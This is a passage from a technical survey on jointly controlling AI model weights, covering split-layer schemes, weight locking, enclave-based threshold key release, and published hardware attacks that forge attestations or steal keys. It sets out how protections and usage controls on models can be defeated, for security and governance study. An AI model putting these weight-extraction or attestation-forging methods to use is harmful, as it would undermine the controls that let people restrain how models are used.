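As in MPC, any holder can stop the model mid-sentence. Some holders can also see what the model is working on, which MPC normally hides. The holder of the first layers receives the prompt, and the holder of the last layers produces the answer. The holders in the middle see only activations, but *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes how an eavesdropper can train a small decoder to turn activations back into the user's text. This is a privacy leak for customers, but holders might also use the same technique to check what they are helping with.

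Splitting also adds little enough overhead that developers can use it from the start of training, so that none of them ever has the complete weights. But the scheme works only if a missing part is hard to replace.

### The model completion problem

Martic and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, who knows the architecture, has all the training data (or the simulator in which an agent learned), and lacks only the other party's weights. The "model completion problem" asks how much training this attacker needs to recover the model's original performance. They measure its hardness as a ratio:

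hardness = training steps needed to repair the model to a given level ÷ training steps the original needed to reach that level

The level depends on a number α between 0 and 1. If ℓ₀ is the model's error before training and ℓ* is the lowest error it reached during training, the level is αℓ* + (1 − α)ℓ₀. Suppose an image classifier gets every answer wrong before training and 40% wrong after. The level is then 40% for α = 1 and 70% for α = 0.5. If the original model took 50,000 steps to reach 40% and the repaired model takes 20,000, the hardness at α = 1 is 20,000/50,000 = 0.4.

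A hardness of 0 means the repair takes no effort, and 1 means the known layers don't help. It can't exceed 1, because the attacker can always discard those layers and train from scratch. The formal definition averages over random variation between runs and uses the fastest repair method available.

### What the 2018 experiments found

The group tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three game-playing agents. Two, A3C and Rainbow, played Atari games, and the third, IMPALA, learned 28 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments. In each trained network, they reset one layer or block of layers to random values. They then tried both retraining the whole network and freezing the known layers while training only the missing ones. On A3C they also tried replacing the missing layers with larger ones, which did worse, and using different random starting values, which made no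 significant difference.

The table gives the median hardness for the easiest and hardest parts to replace, using the faster of the two main methods for each part.

| Network | Full performance (α = 1) | Halfway there (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.39–0.44 | 0.06–0.18 |
| ResNet50 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.02–0.09 |
| A3C | 0.11–0.66 | 0.06–0.42 |
| Rainbow, stored experience erased | 0.70–0.71 | 0.49–0.58 |
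| Rainbow, stored experience kept | 0.39–0.52 | 0.25–0.34 |
| IMPALA | 0.39–0.51 | 0.28–0.62 |

The size of a missing part is a poor predictor of how hard it is to replace. A3C's first layer has 8,192 weights, less than 1% of the total, and a hardness of 0.66, while a later layer with 93% of the weights has a hardness of only 0.33. Dividing a model into shares of equal file size could therefore give the holders very unequal power.

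Agents were generally harder to repair than classifiers, probably because a damaged agent plays badly and has to find useful experience again. Rainbow stores its recent experience, and when the attacker had the original agent's store, the hardness for Rainbow's second layer fell from 0.70 to 0.39. If something similar is true of language models, a large record of a model's past answers would make the model easier to rebuild.

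Partial repair often took far fewer resources. ResNet50 got 90% of the way to its best performance with between 2% and 15% of the resources originally used, depending on the missing part. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that, for three image networks, the more layers an attacker had recovered, the less training data it needed to replace the rest.

### Why the figures are upper bounds

How hard a model is to repair depends on the fastest possible repair method, and no experiment can try every method. A faster method can only lower the measured hardness, and Martic and colleagues thought much faster ones probably existed.

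Their appendix gives a reason to suspect this. ResNet50's hardness at full performance is about 0.35 whether the missing part has 10,000 weights or 6 million. The researchers last reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during retraining, at batch 20,000 of 60,000. Networks often improve sharply after such a reduction, so the 0.35 may mostly reflect its timing. An attacker who reduced the rate earlier might have finished much sooner.

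The tests also left out information that the holders of a split model normally get. If the holders of the parts before and after a missing part collude, they see all of its inputs and outputs. They can train a replacement to imitate it directly, which should be easier than learning from the training data alone. Martic and colleagues mention access to past activations as a question for further work.

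An attacker can sometimes recover one part of a model without being one of the holders. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) recovered the complete last layer of commercial language models through their public interfaces. OpenAI and Google then added defences, but the last layer alone would still be a poor choice for one party's share.

Even if the 40% figure held up, the cost would deter some attackers much more than others. Martic and colleagues suggest that it could be prohibitive for a model that took months or years to train. That is probably right for a thief, but a developer has already paid the full cost once and could pay 40% of it again.

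### Language models with missing layers

Transformers have skip connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. ResNet50 has them too, and it was the easiest of the five networks to repair partially. A language model may also be able to work with a layer missing.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of removing layers, one at a time, from models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Removing some early layers of Qwen or some later layers of Llama made almost no difference, but removing certain others caused steep drops in mathematics and coding performance. A party that held only one layer might therefore have a veto over the model or almost no control over it, and the holders would have to test which.

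They also removed a quarter of the layers, which is roughly the position of four colluding holders out of five. They then fine-tuned what remained on answers written by the intact model, using a single graphics card. Llama got back to about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out an answer. Training specifically on school mathematics problems helped, though not enough:

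| Model | Intact | A quarter of layers removed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |

Mistral-7B reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact. More training is not always enough either. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a Llama model whose makers had removed half the layers and retrained it on about 94 billion tokens. Even after further fine-tuning, it scored about half as high as the original on the same problems and still made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Minitron's makers reported better results after additional training on selected data, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

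These results suggest that a model repaired with little compute remains damaged. They don't show how well an attacker could repair it with a tenth of the original training budget, or by putting new layers in the gap instead of closing it. Damage also matters less for some purposes. Someone who wanted to sort millions of private messages by political opinion might be satisfied with a model that reasons badly, as long as it could still classify them well.

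### Layers that stop fitting together

A thief could break into the holders one after another and copy each part. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, from the company Pluralis Research, prevents this by changing the parts every 30 seconds so that copies from different times don't fit together. Suppose one holder's last step multiplies by 6 and the next holder's first step multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. They pick a random number, say 2, and change their weights to 12 and 2.5. The product is still 30. Next time they pick 3, and the weights become 36 and 0.833. A thief who copied the 12 and later the 0.833 gets 10 instead of 30.

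In the real system, the random number is a random matrix. One holder multiplies it into its weights, its neighbour multiplies in the inverse, and both then discard the matrix. This protects layers in much the same way as refreshing protects key shares. In tests on a model with a billion weights, it added about 3% to response time and 10% to memory use. It added 1.6% to training time.

Pluralis designed the system for a large network of strangers. If an attacker controls a fraction p of the computers, and the network runs R copies of each of S parts, the chance of collecting a matching set within T changes is about

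(T − 2) × (3pR)ˢ

With 1% of the computers, five copies and 20 parts, this probability is about one in 30 billion over a million changes. That figure does not apply to a group of five named holders. Anyone who gets into all five at about the same time has the whole model, and anyone who gets into four has only one part left to rebuild.

The Pluralis group also tested whether an attacker could retrain mismatched parts until they worked together. They took Llama-3.2-1B with every layer from a different time, which at first predicted text no better than an untrained model. Retraining it to a fixed standard took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that standard from scratch. This falls short of the goal set in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which introduced the idea and required extraction to cost more than training from scratch. The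 later paper argues that even 10% of the computation for training from scratch would probably be out of reach for individual attackers and coalitions. That may be true of volunteers on the internet but not of a large AI company.

If the same prompt runs through the model at both times, an attack takes much less work because the attacker can calculate how to convert one part to fit the other. The Pluralis group considers this easy to prevent, but it could be harder in a small group whose members choose the prompts themselves. The experiments were simulations on a single machine. The developers also warn that if nobody can extract a model, nobody can easily inspect it or switch it off.

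### Permission for every prompt

A different approach gives everyone the model file but makes it useless without the owner's permission. In *OML* (short for open-access, monetizable and loyal), Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) describe a scheme in which a user sends the owner a short code computed from the prompt. The owner uses a secret key to turn the code into a permission token. The model answers properly only when it receives the prompt with its matching token.

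In principle, several holders could control this well by splitting the key and issuing tokens by threshold signature. Each token works for only one prompt, and the holders would never have to release the weights to anyone. They would have to insist on seeing the prompt, because the code can hide the prompt's contents.

Enforcing the token requirement is difficult because a user with the file can delete a simple check for the token. Cheng and colleagues prove that a secure version exists if "indistinguishability obfuscation" is possible for the model. This scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. No known method is anywhere near fast enough for a large neural network. Cheng and colleagues also prove that a user who collects enough authorised answers can train a copy, so even an ideal scheme would have to limit how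 many answers users get.

The version they built, OML 1.0, doesn't block unauthorised use. It trains the model to give distinctive responses to secret prompts, so the owner can later identify the model and make an unauthorised user forfeit a deposit. They call this "next-day security". It could work for a company that wants its licence fees, but the loss of a deposit won't deter someone who is using the model to take over a government.

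### Keeping back a few important weights

Keyed models can also be distributed as a nearly complete file that works badly without a secret. In AdaLoc, described in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the secret is a set of ordinary weights. The owner ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights, removes the top 5%, and keeps them as the "key". Later updates change only the weights in the key, so the owner doesn't need to redistribute the rest of the model.

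Without the key, one image model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 categories, fell to 1.02%, about the same as guessing. With earlier schemes, accuracies were still 76% or more after an update. Wang and colleagues tested six models, three for images and three for text, all small by current standards.

Holders could split this key with Shamir's scheme, but for a trillion-weight model each share would be about 50 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and whoever combined the shares would still have the complete model. For joint control, encrypting the whole file with AES and splitting the AES key seems better in almost every way, because the shares are tiny and a thief who takes the file gets no usable neurons, rather than 95% of them.

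The evidence for AdaLoc's security is also weaker than the accuracy figures suggest, because they show how badly the locked model works, not how hard it is to repair. Martic and colleagues expected that weights missing from every layer would be easier to replace than a whole missing layer, because dropout, a common training method, already prepares networks to work despite scattered gaps. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) did measure the difficulty of repair for another kind of lock. Undoing that lock took about 50 times as much computation as an ordinary fine-tuning run, which would discourage a hobbyist but not a large developer.

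Some related schemes keep a small secret part of the model in an enclave and the rest, disguised, on an ordinary graphics chip. One of them hides only about 0.002% of the weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presents a systematic attack on these schemes and suggests possible repairs. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke ArrowCloak, one of the more elaborate schemes.

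### Tested difficulty and proof

Several systems speed up MPC by showing one party the activations in a random order, so that it can compute softmax and GELU in plaintext. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that recovered close copies of the weights of two small language models for about one dollar in queries, without having to guess the order. The systems' designers had argued that nobody could guess it, since even 100 numbers have about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, far more than the 10⁷⁷ possible AES keys.

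*Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) attacked a related scheme that combines shuffling with homomorphic encryption. The attack recovered a summary of each layer's weights, though not the weights themselves, and choosing a new order for every query didn't prevent this. It doesn't work on some other schemes that keep the activations encrypted or secret-shared. Das and colleagues count the attacks on split and shuffled models among the main developments of 2026.

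A scheme can pass its designers' own tests and still be insecure, as TaylorMLP shows. It lets a developer publish a model with some of its weights replaced by a mathematical series, so that people can run the model slowly but supposedly can't read the original weights. In *Taylor Unswift* (2024), the scheme's designers tested it by resetting the hidden weights and trying to relearn them from the model's outputs. The resulting model was useless, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) above 250, compared with 12.7 for the original. Eight months later, in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) extracted the original weights from the published version.

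Yang and colleagues argue that such schemes need the kind of proof cryptographers expect, which shows that anyone who can recover the weights could also solve a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. Shamir's scheme has an even stronger guarantee, because too few shares contain no information about the secret. When a block of layers is missing, the only evidence of how hard it is to replace comes from the repair methods people have tried. The remaining layers were trained to work with the missing ones, so they contain some information about them, but nobody has shown how much.

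## Releasing the key only to verified hardware

When three of five holders release a key to an ordinary computer, whoever runs that computer gets the weights. An enclave lets the holders decrypt a model without handing it to anyone. They send their key shares only after the hardware has shown which program is running. The model then runs in plaintext, usually at most of its normal speed, but the holders have to trust the chip makers and the program they approved.

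### Enclaves on processors and AI chips

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists three properties of an enclave. Even the machine's operating system can't read the enclave's memory. Debugging tools are off, so nobody can pause the program and look inside. The hardware can attest to which program it is running.

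Intel's older technology, SGX, isolates a single program. Its successor TDX, like AMD's SEV-SNP, isolates a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never has. Virtual machines are easier to work with because ordinary AI software runs in them unchanged. But users then have to trust a complete operating system instead of a small program, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out.

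Large models run mostly on AI chips, so the protection has to cover them too. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the processor and the AI chip agree on a key at start-up and encrypt everything they send each other. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, doesn't encrypt its own memory or protect the fast links between chips. The newer Blackwell generation does both. The links matter most for the largest models, which don't fit on one chip.

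### Measurement and attestation

As an enclave starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the software is different. Together, these hashes make up the enclave's "measurement".

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how an outsider checks a machine that combines a TDX processor with an NVIDIA chip. On the processor, an Intel enclave signs the measurement with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel. The NVIDIA chip creates a signing key each time it starts and certifies it with an identity key built into the chip. The outsider follows both chains of certificates to the manufacturers, checks that neither manufacturer has revoked them, and compares the measurements with expected values, which NVIDIA supplies for its chip.

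A correct measurement at start-up doesn't rule out interference later. Many data centres manage their software with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues warn that its administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges. Their system therefore measures the AI application itself, sends keys only to that application, and disables the functions that copy out its memory. These precautions are essential for joint control because the administrator may work for the company that the holders want to restrain.

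### Designs with one key broker

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the weights stay encrypted in ordinary storage, and a key management service holds the key that decrypts them. The enclave creates a new public-private key pair and sends the service an attestation that includes the public key. If the attestation is valid, the service encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends the result back to the enclave.

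The service can run in one of three places. The developer's account with the cloud provider is the most convenient, but someone who took over the administrator's login could edit the release policy and give themselves the key. A machine the developer owns avoids that risk but is harder to build securely. The third option is to run the service inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected memory. RAND, a US research institute, has defined five security levels for model weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the top two effectively require this option. They also suggest keeping the service offline for especially risky models, except when someone needs to load the weights.

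Each of the three versions uses a single service to protect the developer's weights from the cloud company. None of them restrains the developer. The paper briefly mentions encrypting weights from the start of training so that even the developer can't read them, but treats this as out of scope. It also warns that anyone who can edit the release policy can in effect decrypt the model.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the key to a single, separate "key-release authority", which enforces a policy written by the model's provider. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator and a malicious program supplied by the model's provider among the dangers its design doesn't cover. *C8s* (2026), a design for groups of confidential servers, also relies on one broker for model weights and other secrets.

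A newer design, the Weight Custody Manifest, comes closer to joint control. The confidential computing company OPAQUE released it in September 2026 as an open standard for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the enclave first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The enclave's attestation then ties together the challenge, the measurement and a key for the reply. If everything matches the agreed conditions, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only that enclave can read it.

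OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the model's builder and a "custodian" set those conditions by both signing the manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved programs. But the custodian alone runs the broker. Requiring both signatures prevents either party from changing the rules alone, but the key is still in one place, and a custodian who ignored the manifest could presumably send it to anyone.

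The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused after the measurement was changed. A test suite of 91 checks also passed, but Pogorelec notes that it uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of AI chips. These results show that the software applies its rules correctly, but not that any hardware keeps the weights secret. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on a real H100 and on Intel and AMD servers. Even on real hardware, a valid signature doesn't rule out that an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip.

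### A release by three of five holders

A group can replace the single broker by splitting the key with Shamir's scheme. Suppose the developer has encrypted the weights with AES, five holders each have one share of the AES key, and they have all agreed on one approved program. A release could then work like this:

1. The operator starts the program in an enclave and copies the encrypted weights onto the machine. The program creates a new pair of keys. The private key stays in the enclave, and the public one is the transport key.
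2. Each holder sends the enclave a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
3. The enclave obtains an attestation that covers its measurement, all five challenges and the transport key. It sends this to the holders with the attestations of the AI chips.
4. Each holder checks the signatures and certificates, looks for its own challenge, confirms that debugging is off, and compares the measurement with the approved program's.
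5. Three holders agree to the release. Each encrypts its share with the transport key and sends it.
6. The enclave decrypts the three shares and combines them into the AES key. It then decrypts the weights, loads them onto the AI chips, and erases the key and the shares. Neither the operator nor any holder sees the key.

The challenges prevent the operator from using an old attestation. Without them, someone could record an attestation today, break into that enclave months later to get its private key, and then ask for the shares. The operator could also forward a genuine enclave's attestation but have the replies sent to a laptop. The transport key defeats this attack because only the enclave can decrypt the shares.

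A wrong share does little damage. AES in its usual mode detects an incorrect key immediately, and if all five holders respond, the enclave can try the ten possible sets of three shares until one works.

An enclave can also help key holders check what an encrypted file contains, which key splitting alone doesn't let them do. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a system for testing models confidentially, has the enclave create a key pair tied to its measured software. The developer encrypts the model with the public key. The enclave decrypts the model, makes a compressed version, and signs the hashes of both. Holders could use the same method to confirm that they are guarding the model that an evaluator tested. The enclave could also generate the AES key and split it, so that the developer never learned it. Neither step would show that the developer had erased its own copy of the weights.

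The five holders are less independent than they look because they all rely on the same attestations. Anyone who can forge a signature from Intel or NVIDIA can deceive all five, even if each holder runs different software. This risk remains as long as they approve only one type of hardware.

In large services, machines start and stop all the time, according to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. Five organisations can't meet for every restart, so each holder would probably run an automatic broker that releases its share to any enclave with an approved measurement. Alternatively, the holders could release the key once to a long-running enclave, which would pass it on to other enclaves after checking them. In both cases, the people in charge would make their decision when they approve the program, and later releases would be automatic.

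### Working systems with several key holders

Companies already use parts of this procedure for other secrets. The Aggregation Service, which Google designed for its Privacy Sandbox, measures how well adverts worked from encrypted reports sent by browsers and phones. According to Accenture, two coordinators each hold part of the decryption key. Google's *Coordinator Purpose In Aggregation Service* explains that the private keys can be fetched only from inside an enclave. Google's *Validating the security of the Aggregation Service* adds that the coordinators must approve each job. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system, including its split-key cryptography.

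*Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes Microsoft's software for groups that share a database without fully trusting one another. The consortium members control the system and can write their own voting rules, while separate companies operate the machines. According to Microsoft, the software splits a key into shares for the members and sets how many shares are needed to recover the system after a failure. This is close to what joint control of a model needs, although the software protects database records rather than model weights. Microsoft is retiring its hosted version of the framework and recommends a different product.

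Station70, which sells recovery of encrypted backups, comes closest to the six steps above. Its enclave rebuilds a backup key from three shares, all of which are required, using the same mathematics as Shamir's scheme. The customer's approving staff unlock one share, a separate hardware module unlocks another, and a cloud key service unlocks the third.

Several groups have proposed this idea for AI models but haven't built it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that only authorised chips should be able to decrypt a locked model, and that several parties could authorise the release together. *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, which the non-profit OpenMined submitted to the US government during the Biden administration, describes a company, a national regulator and an ethics committee sharing control of a model in an enclave. Any two of them could approve a use. OpenMined said that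 no complete system existed, but thought one could be ready for large-scale use in two to three years. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a complete system for a large model's weights.

### The approved program becomes the rule

Once the enclave has loaded the weights, the holders can no longer use their shares to control the model. The approved program's code determines what people can do with it, so the group's agreement is only as reliable as that code.

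A well-designed program can give the holders much more control than key splitting alone. For example, it can log every request. But the enclave's only outside connection runs through the operator's machine, so the operator could block the log entries. The program should therefore withhold each answer until enough holders have returned a signed receipt.

The program can also limit the number of requests. If the operator restarts the machine to reset the counter, the enclave loses the decrypted weights, and three holders have to release the key again. The holders still need to track how many copies they allow, because ten enclaves with a limit of 1,000 requests a day each can together answer 10,000 a day. ENCLAVEX's key service registers each virtual machine so that no duplicate can get the keys.

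Permission can also expire. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, an enclave must renew its authorisation at regular intervals or stop serving and wipe its key. Holders can therefore still stop the model after releasing the key, which they couldn't do if they had released it to an ordinary computer. If each renewal needs approval from three of five holders, any three can stop the model by refusing. But expiry depends on a clock that the operator can't turn back, and Siddique notes that the deployment team has to supply one. Each renewal could instead allow a fixed amount of output, such as 100,000 tokens, which the program can count without a clock.

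Perhaps most importantly, the program can restrict how the model is used. It could require two of three holders to read and sign each request, as in OpenMined's proposal, or send every request through a filter that the holders had agreed on. It could also block fine-tuning, so that nobody could train away the model's refusals.

If the program instead answers any request that the developer signs, the hardware will enforce that rule too, no matter how independent the key holders are. Siddique makes the same point about theft: "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function."

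Holders therefore need to know what the program does, and a measurement only identifies it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend giving all parties the source code, but whoever compiles it could add something to the program. Their best remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the resulting files are identical. Some companies are becoming more open in this way for commercial reasons. The AI company Cohere plans to publish the complete serving software behind its confidential Model Vault, so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak customers' data, according to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*.

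The holders would have a lot of code to check. An enclave for a language model may contain a Linux kernel, chip drivers and a large AI library such as PyTorch, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in any of them endangers everything inside the enclave. A holder such as a court or a small charity would have to hire experts. If all five holders hired the same experts, or trusted the developer's own review, they would all be relying on a single review.

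Every software update that changes the measured code produces a new measurement, which the holders have to approve before the updated program can get the key. They also have to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise, an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, get the key because that version is still approved, and exploit the flaw to read the weights. When a serious flaw is found, the holders have to choose between rushing their review of the fix and leaving the model offline. They may be tempted to let the developer approve updates alone, which would allow the developer to approve a program that exports the weights.

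### What enclaves cost in speed

An enclave's performance overhead depends more on the software than on the encryption. The most detailed measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they ran the same models on the same machine, an Intel server with eight Blackwell B200 chips, and changed only whether confidential mode was on.

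A model with 229 billion weights lost about 3% of its throughput when spread over eight chips and 1.5% over four. But with standard software, an 8-billion-weight model on a single chip lost 34% to 39%.

Asad and Grunseid traced this loss to the exchanges between the processor and the AI chip. Normally, the processor copies each new token from the chip while the chip works on the next one. In confidential mode, the standard software makes the chip wait for the copy to finish. Each command to the chip also takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test with a 9-billion-weight model, the processor sent about 185 commands per step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands in advance and sending them together, and by copying tokens in the background. With both changes, a 72-billion-weight model on one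 chip ran at almost full speed for most requests.

Encrypting the links between chips causes a slowdown that software can't remove. It mainly affects prompt processing, so it slows short answers most. On eight chips, performance fell by 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens, though single runs varied by about two percentage points. Training, which involves much more traffic between chips, took 11% to 13% longer in two of three tests and 24% longer in the third, which used a more compact number format. The training slowdown would matter to a developer who wanted to keep the weights in enclaves during training too.

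Other groups found larger losses on older chips. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested models with 7 and 30 billion weights on one H100 in Google's cloud. Total output fell 15% for the smaller model, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and 17% for the larger, from 994 to 820. The paper reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed. Secure Boot, a security feature, was off during these tests.

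| Study | Set-up | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, 229 billion weights, tuned software | 3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, 8 billion weights, standard software | 34–39% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training models with 41 and 43 billion weights | 11–13% more time per step |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 7 and 30 billion weights | 21–30% more latency |
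| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, 7 billion weights | 4–8% less throughput |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, 8 billion weights | 35–63% throughput overhead |

The highest overhead in the table, 63%, is for one request at a time. It fell to 35% with 64 requests at once, as would be expected if most of the loss comes from fixed delays at each step. Jointly held models that answer only a few important questions would often run one request at a time, but the delay would hardly matter. Even if an enclave doubled the time for a 20-second answer, the holders would wait 40 seconds, compared with about 53 hours for a 500-token answer under Sigma's projection for multi-party computation.

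None of these figures covers a model spread over several servers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation and start-up take, or the traffic between servers. They say this traffic is likely to be slow because, in confidential mode, a network card can't write directly to an AI chip's memory, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 normally.

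Holders of a single copy may be able to avoid the problem. A server with eight B200s has about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each, with room left for intermediate results. Companies that serve millions of people often divide the work between servers, with some processing prompts and others generating answers. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be harder to set up in confidential mode, and they have no measurement of the overhead.

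## How enclave protection has been broken

Chip makers design enclaves to keep out whoever controls a server's software, but most of their guarantees no longer hold once someone attaches equipment to the circuit board. A bank that rents a cloud server can usually accept this risk, because the cloud company guards its buildings and has little to gain from robbing its customers. When several parties share control of a model, the operator may be the party that the others want to restrain. If an AI company runs the model in its own data centre, the head of the company can send a technician to any machine for as long as an attack takes.

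*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in blockchain services, which let strangers join from anywhere as long as their hardware attests correctly. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists data-centre staff, tampering during delivery, and legal compulsion as other routes to the machine.

### Memory encryption that repeats itself

A server processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers used encryption whose output never repeated, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. To cover a terabyte, Intel switched to deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the connection between processor and memory can't decrypt the traffic, but can see when a value recurs and sometimes work out a secret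 key from the pattern. The processor also can't check that the data it reads back is the latest version.

Three attacks in autumn 2025 exploited this design with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium built one for less than 50 euros. Their attack, Battering RAM, gave them access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, although both companies had issued software fixes after the group's previous attack. WireTap used second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000 to take the attestation key from an Intel SGX server, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

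In October 2025, TEE.fail extended the problem to DDR5, the current type of memory. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on equipment, which earlier work had estimated would cost around $170,000. They extracted a key from an Intel server with all its security updates and could use it to sign a valid attestation for any program, even one running on an unprotected computer. They also recovered signing keys from a program inside an enclave on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, both of which an operator has. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

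Chuang and colleagues then ran AI workloads without an enclave and still passed NVIDIA's attestation check. They presented a forged Intel attestation alongside a genuine NVIDIA one from a different computer, so they didn't need to break an NVIDIA chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode needs an enclave on the processor. A break in the processor therefore undermines the protection on the AI chip too.

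### The attacks of 2026

DDRop, an attack published in September 2026, can tamper with DDR5 memory as well as observe it, using parts that cost $159. Without stealing a key, De Meulemeester and colleagues used it to give a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and Intel's hardware then signed the false attestation. Intel offers a stronger memory-protection mode that stops DDRop from reading other people's virtual machines, but not from forging attestations.

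Some attacks on AMD servers don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed one in April, called Fabricked, that let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestations, with a 100% success rate. *Mior* (2026) achieves much the same through a different flaw. The Mior attack requires control of the server's start-up firmware and of the software that manages its virtual machines, but AMD's SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against an attacker who controls both.

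Skyfall, a third attack on AMD, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers had modified the machine to pause while the key was exposed, though they say a real attacker could succeed without this modification. Key theft is particularly serious for joint control because the enclave that combines the holders' shares briefly holds the complete 32-byte AES key. An attacker who already has the encrypted file could steal that key instead of copying a terabyte of weights out of protected memory.

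| Attack | Hardware | Conditions | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Physical access | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Physical access | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Physical access, control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys, other keys from inside enclaves |
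| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Malicious host, no physical access | Protected memory, forged attestations |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Brief physical access, control of the server's software | On TDX, protected memory and forged attestations |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, tested on one Zen 5 processor | Control of start-up firmware and virtualisation software | Protected memory, forged attestations |
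| Skyfall (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of virtualisation software | Processor state, a disk-encryption key |

### Attacks on the weights and the AI chips

Repeated ciphertexts can also leak information about a model's weights. In *HyperTheft* (2024), Yuan, Liu and colleagues recorded when ciphertexts repeated as a neural network ran in an enclave, and trained a second network to turn that record into working weights. These weights did the same task as the originals with 77% to 97% accuracy, though they weren't identical to them. The attacker didn't need to query the model or know its structure.

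The method is a poor fit for large language models, and stealing the decryption key looks much easier. Yuan and colleagues tested networks that sort inputs into classes or predict a number. For a task with many classes, they build a separate yes-or-no network for each class and observe at least one run for each. A language model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens and runs mostly on an AI chip rather than the processor.

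*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) identifies a weakness in a common way of keeping only part of a language model in an enclave. The method prepares a fixed set of secrets in advance and keeps reusing them.

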